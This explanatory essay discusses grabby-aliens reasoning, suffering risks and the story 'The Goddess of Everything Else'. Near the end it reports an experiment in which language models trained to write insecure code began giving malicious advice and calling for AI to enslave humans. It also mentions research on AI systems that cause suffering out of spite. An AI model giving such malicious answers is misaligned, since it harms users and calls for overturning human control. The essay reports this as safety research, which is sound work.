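Hanson replied to the critics under the first video that "we are in fact weird in some ways", and that no theory can explain them all. He said we should look for explanations that make us less unusual, but may not always find them. This is fair, but as one reader answered, a theory supported mainly by the fact that it makes us less unusual gains little if it makes us more unusual in another way. The problem would not arise if grabby civilizations consisted of machines without experiences, as some commenters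 suggested, but nothing in the paper requires this.

### Other ways of reasoning about our place

In 2022, Tristan Cook tested how much depends on these assumptions, using a more detailed model with uncertainty about every parameter. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, the random pick is from all possible observers, which favours theories on which more observers like you exist.

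The self-indication assumption made Cook almost certain that humanity would have many grabby neighbours in future. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption instead. With observers in civilizations like ours as the reference class, that assumption gave about an 85% chance that no grabby civilizations lie in the part of the future we could reach. The easiest way to make humans typical was to suppose that small stars rarely have advanced life, so no deadline was needed. If we are certain that planets of small stars can support advanced life, grabby neighbours become likely under the self-sampling assumption too.

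Cook also found an apparent inconsistency in the original argument. Earth's remaining time suggests several hard steps only if we compare Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long. Among those planets, humans are not especially early. We look early among all civilizations, including those on long-lived planets, but in that comparison our earliness is evidence against many hard steps. After Hanson responded, Cook accepted other reasons to expect many hard steps, such as the apparent difficulty of particular evolutionary changes. In further calculations, though, the deadline was still too weak to make the combination of many steps and long-lived planets a good fit.

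Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend part of what Byrnes rejected. A random draw need not be a real event. In a game show with a prize behind one of three doors, you can give each door a one in three chance even if nobody chose the prize's door at random. They also argue that the reference class does not affect the conclusion as long as it is large enough for the question. Looking only at the first 14 billion years would therefore be a mistake if the question is about civilizations across all of time.

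However, Brewer and colleagues argue that the draw is over individuals. Counting civilizations instead gives the same result only if we expect them to have similar populations, which is clearly wrong when some are grabby. They also accept the doomsday argument but think its effect is modest. They take our position near a Sun-like star as evidence that small stars don't host the large majority of observers, which weakens the reason for thinking we are early. Life around small stars could still be fairly common and lie mostly in the far future.

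### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge the start of the argument in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, where they propose that there were no hard steps. Complex life may have needed conditions that Earth did not yet have, such as enough oxygen, and may have evolved fairly quickly once they existed. On this view, humans appeared late because the planet took a long time to change. This contradicts Carter's assumption that the timing of evolution was mostly a matter of luck. It would also remove the enormous advantage of long-lived planets, and with it most of the case that we are early.

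Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, that any single change might have waited for the right conditions. But the major changes seem to be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, at intervals similar to the time Earth has left. We would expect this if there were hard steps, while on the rival view it looks like a coincidence. This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on which changes we count as major.

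Hanson also replies that we see no aliens, so if intelligent life arises easily, something else must stop it from spreading, and that obstacle probably still lies ahead of us. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* also credits hard steps with giving the simplest explanation for why we see no aliens. Mills and colleagues expect future observations of Earth-like planets to help settle whether there were hard steps, since without them many older planets of this kind should show signs of life or even technology.

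The idea of a deadline does not depend on the outcome. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) leaves out hard steps and assumes that expanding civilizations or machines appear at a constant rate after a starting date. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and the first could appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one for every million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one for every billion galaxies would be enough. The argument also requires only that the changes they make prevent new observers from arising, whether or not those changes are visible.

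This shows how easily a few expanding civilizations could fill the universe, but it is not evidence that any exist. To argue that some do, Kipping uses the self-indication assumption. A higher rate produces more civilizations but leaves less empty space for new ones, and the number of observers like us is greatest when about 63% of the universe is full. This is not far from the 40 to 50% that Hanson and colleagues estimate, but it relies on an assumption about observers that is at least as controversial as theirs.

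## What the future could contain: the s-risks video and "The Goddess of Everything Else"

The videos about settling space and meeting aliens cover how much of the universe could fill with life. Bostrom's argument for safety also assumes that this life would be worth living. Liu and Writer question that assumption in the May 2024 video *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*. The channel's 2023 animation of "The Goddess of Everything Else" is more hopeful, showing life becoming kinder as it spreads.

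### What counts as an s-risk

The s-risks video starts with Bostrom's way of comparing risks by scope, which is how many individuals a risk affects, and severity, which is how badly it affects each of them. A fatal car crash has a small scope and a high severity. If a famous painting burned, billions of people might miss the chance to see it, but none would lose much. Human extinction is high in both scope and severity. An s-risk is higher still in both, because it involves more beings than would otherwise exist and makes their lives worse than not existing.

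The video quotes its definition of s-risks from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works mainly on s-risks. For them, an s-risk is the chance of an event that would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, judged against the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for effective altruists, uses a fixed standard instead. The suffering must be severe and spread across the cosmos, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

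Whether factory farming counts as an s-risk depends on the definition. One viewer wanted everyone to agree that it is an s-risk that has already happened. Another replied that a century of factory farming does not outweigh hundreds of millions of years of suffering among wild animals. To match the total from 300 million years of wild nature, a century of factory farming would have to cause about three million times as much suffering per year. It therefore almost certainly falls short of Daniel's standard, although Daniel considers each animal's suffering roughly as severe as in an s-risk.

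Under Althaus and Gloor's definition, whether an amount of suffering is significant depends on how much suffering we expect in the future. A century of suffering on one planet is insignificant if suffering will probably spread to many planets. But if humanity will probably never leave Earth, factory farming could be a large share of the suffering we can still prevent.

Neither definition requires the future as a whole to be worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk. Many people would prefer such a future to an empty universe, so the video's title fits only some s-risks.

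### Reasons for concern and proposed remedies

Liu and Writer give four reasons to take s-risks seriously:

- If humanity spreads through space, there could be trillions of times as many beings capable of suffering as there are today, and some might be artificial.
- Technology increases people's power to do harm as well as good.
- Terrible suffering can happen without anyone wanting it.
- People can make it less likely by acting now.

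Their examples include galaxies under warring dictators, factory farms on billions of planets, and a conscious computer program that is in pain and cannot tell anyone. Someone might copy such a program onto billions of computers without noticing that it is suffering.

They suggest extending moral concern to more kinds of beings and keeping power away from people with the traits of history's worst dictators. They also recommend curing painful diseases and strengthening institutions that promote peace.

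Wider moral concern is a sensible answer to accident and neglect. The advice about dictators is harder to follow. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on traits such as sadism and psychopathy, warns that people with these traits can be hard to recognise, partly because they may also have moral convictions. Curing diseases is clearly worthwhile, but the video hardly explains how it would affect other galaxies in the distant future.

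### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Liu and Writer reply to the charge that s-risks are science fiction by noting that H. G. Wells imagined nuclear war in a 1914 novel. The example shows that strange predictions can come true, though most don't.

A better reply is that things could go wrong in many ways. If ten independent scenarios each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* makes this argument and adds that industrial animal farming could still spread even if digital minds turned out to be impossible.

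However, the scenarios are not fully independent, because nearly all of them require a population far larger than Earth's. If the chance of such a population were only 2%, the combined probability of those scenarios could not exceed 2%, however many we listed.

The video also compares preventing s-risks to wearing a seatbelt, which people do even though their risk of dying in a car accident is only about 1 in 10,000 a year. That figure comes from counting deaths, and there is nothing similar to count for s-risks. Daniel says only that s-risks don't seem much less likely than human extinction caused by AI.

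Optimists object that hardly anyone wants suffering and that better technology should make it easier to avoid. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, answers that factory farming arose because it was an efficient way to produce meat, and that suffering was never its purpose. Althaus and Gloor admit that similar accidents might also create happiness, but they still expect accidents to do more harm than good, partly because what people value is complicated and unlikely to arise by chance.

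### The lottery argument

Althaus and Gloor compare possible futures to lottery tickets. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, and preventing s-risks is like making the tickets better on average. Let S be the chance that humanity survives and V the average value of the futures in which it does. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the future is S × V. Forethought's *Supplement* to its *Better Futures* essays uses the same formula. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V, and raising the average value by one unit adds S.

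| Average value if humanity survives | Expected value at 80% survival | Effect of one more point of survival | Effect of one more unit of average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| −10 | −8 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

Improving the average value is worth the same in both cases, but raising the chance of survival does harm if the average is negative. These numbers aren't enough to decide where to spend money, because raising the average by one unit might cost far more than raising the chance of survival by one point.

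People can also disagree about the average while expecting the same future. Suppose the future contains 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Someone who weighs them equally values it at +10, while someone who thinks suffering matters twice as much values it at 30 − 40 = −10. Preventing extinction is good only if the ratio of happiness to suffering, here 1.5, is greater than the weight one gives to suffering.

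Althaus and Gloor expect that ratio to be above one and plausibly quite a bit higher, which the video doesn't mention. They are less confident that a typical future would be good, since most of the happiness they expect comes from a few unlikely but wonderful futures. They also reject a million-to-one estimate that some well-known effective altruists gave them.

A small chance of a very bad future can still dominate the calculation. Suppose the average of +10 already includes a 1% chance of a future worth −1,000. Replacing half of that chance with neutral futures would raise the average by 5 and the expected value by 4. Removing all risk of extinction would raise the expected value by only 2. But this result depends on the −1,000 figure, which nobody can measure, so it has the same problem as Bostrom's argument, which also relies on tiny probabilities and huge stakes.

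### Does the argument favour extinction?

One viewer asked whether people should want humanity to die out if that would prevent an s-risk. Another thought they should if the s-risk were likely enough. On the arithmetic alone, the second viewer is right. With an average of −10, the present prospects are worth −8, which is worse than the 0 for extinction.

Other viewers gave practical reasons against it. The kinds of disorder that make extinction more likely may also make s-risks more likely, and the same effort could go directly into preventing s-risks. Human extinction would also leave wild animals behind, and if grabby aliens exist, they might settle the galaxies anyway. Althaus and Gloor want people who focus on suffering to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction. Liu and Writer point out that nobody has to choose between suffering and an empty universe. If one galaxy were full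 of misery and many others were happy, the obvious response would be to free the people in the miserable one.

These are good replies, but they don't remove the conflict between the two aims. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that an effort to secure a long and happy future might make it long without making it happy, so the effort also raises the chance of a long and miserable future.

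Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks the problem goes beyond averages. Driving fast to get an injured person to hospital can be right even if it puts pedestrians at slight risk, but it would be wrong to put them at risk just to increase somebody's pleasure. Knutsson sees the same wrong in large-scale space settlement, because the people who suffered in a bad future would not be the people who would have been happy in a good one, and none of them could consent. Knutsson therefore thinks efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

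This is a reasonable objection to the idea that other people's happiness can cancel out the suffering of future victims. But it may also imply that having children is wrong, which most people do not believe, since a child cannot consent to the risk of a terrible life either.

### Conflict and the research since 2024

Another viewer was surprised that the video left out cooperation between AI systems, a priority of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The script includes war and coercion as causes of suffering in only one sentence and doesn't explain how they could lead to an s-risk.

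Daniel illustrates the mechanism with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man wants a digital copy of a woman to run her owner's house. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He cares about her suffering only as a way to make her obey. Althaus and Gloor note that such threats could be used to extort anyone who cares about the victims. Wider moral concern, the first of the video's remedies, would not prevent this and might make the threats more effective.

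The Center published a detailed research plan on the problem, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, in April 2026. It describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

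Another method is to give the successor a "surrogate goal", a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. Anyone who wants to threaten it then has a reason to target the new goal. If the new goal is harmless, carrying out the threat doesn't have to hurt anyone.

These methods could backfire, because making conflict less harmful may encourage everyone to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out. These arguments are still mostly theoretical.

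The Center on Long-Term Risk has also moved beyond studying conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers AI systems that might cause suffering out of spite, sadism or a wish to punish, a concern similar to the one about malevolent leaders in the video. There is some evidence that malice can arise by accident. In an experiment listed in the Center's *Research*, training language models to write insecure code also made some of them give malicious advice and call for AI to enslave humans. Giving such answers is very different from having a lasting desire to make others suffer, but nobody had trained the models to give them.

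A possible remedy is to ask for the unwanted trait during training. In a simple test, researchers trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, while instructing it to speak Spanish. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. The instruction had kept it from learning Spanish as a general habit.

Other recent work concerns the video's example of a suffering program. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that if people failed to recognise conscious AI systems, the resulting suffering could exceed all the suffering humans have ever inflicted. That is a lower threshold than Daniel's, which also counts the suffering of wild animals. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall in the decade after the first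 one exists.

### The story of the two goddesses

Scott Alexander first published *The Goddess of Everything Else* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2015. Rational Animations released its version under the same title on 13 July 2023. Robert Miles narrates it, and Liv Boeree, who covers similar topics on her own YouTube channel, voices both goddesses.

The Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER". Single cells fight in the swamps. The Goddess of Everything Else shows them flowers, tigers and dolphins, but they say they can only obey their maker. She replies that by multiplying they will serve her too. Cells join to form plants and animals, which reach new islands and outbreed the cells that stayed behind.

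The Goddess of Cancer raises her left hand and some cells inside the animals turn into tumours, then raises her right and the animals kill one another. The Goddess of Everything Else responds with visions of beehives, families and friendship, and the animals form packs and herds while humans build villages. The Goddess of Cancer then uses her left hand to make individuals steal from their groups and her right to send the groups to war.

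Next, the humans see a vision of art, science and cities without hunger. They object that neighbours would kill any tribe that disarmed. The Goddess of Everything Else promises that chiefs who pursue the vision will have richer empires, and the tribes grow into civilizations. Cancer answers with riots and civil wars, then nuclear missiles, but the survivors rebuild.

Finally, the Goddess of Everything Else describes a galaxy full of different minds, free of the drives that evolution gave them. People say again that their nature binds them, but she laughs and tells them that she has removed every trace of it over the ages. They leave Earth and spread across the stars.

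### The biology behind the story

Cancer's left hand causes cheating within groups, and her right hand causes conflict between them. Biologists use the same distinction to explain how cooperation can spread even though cheats do better within every group.

Suppose one group has 80 cooperators and 20 cheats, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 cheats. Each cooperator has 1 + 2p offspring on average, where p is the share of cooperators in its group. Each cheat has 0.2 more, because it avoids the burden of helping. After one generation, the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 79% in the first group and from 20% to 18% in the second. But the first group grows much faster, so the overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 56%.

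If the groups stayed separate, cheats would eventually take over both. Cooperation lasts only if something restrains cheats or keeps cooperators together. Nearly all the cells in an animal's body come from one fertilised egg and share almost the same genes, so they usually gain nothing by competing. Mutations can still make a cell multiply at the body's expense, as happens in cancer. A YouTube viewer admired the goddess's name because "cancer" means both the disease and a crab.

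Not every example in the story needs competition between groups. A fish may join a school simply because it is safer among other fish.

### Does the happy ending follow?

A year before the story, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) described the same kind of competition with a much darker result. The essay is about multipolar traps, in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. If one factory saves money by skipping safety equipment, its rivals may have to do the same or go out of business. Once they all skip it, they are all less safe and none is ahead. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to stop such competition and protect human values.

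The essay and the story are compatible. Competition preserves art, friendship and mercy when they help a group win, and destroys them when they get in the way. In the first three rounds, the Goddess of Everything Else offers only things that also bring success. Cooperation within a group still does not protect outsiders, as when peaceful trading societies built factory farms.

The last round is different because she just announces that the old drives are gone. People might remove them by rewriting their genes, but anyone who kept them could still expand faster. Hanson expects some civilizations to become grabby for the same reason. The happy ending therefore needs something to restrain those who keep competing. Alexander provides it in the final vision, where the beings live under "omnibenevolent angels" who closely resemble the Gardener. The story does not explain where the angels come from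 or why they stay good.

Viewers liked the story whether or not they accepted this ending. Several noticed that the Goddess of Everything Else changes her appearance in each round while her rival always looks the same. One enjoyed the idea that the two would fight forever and that life could only become less cruel, although the fight ends in the story. Another reader thought the ending might be naive and feared that removing human instincts would also remove beauty.

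Readers of the original story had compared it to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that saw the material world as the work of a lesser or evil creator. One reader pointed out that goodness in the story comes from escaping nature, whereas some Christian thinkers believe it comes from perfecting nature.

The story has also become a reading for Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter celebration. Alexander's *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)* has lines for two readers and leaves out the tumours.
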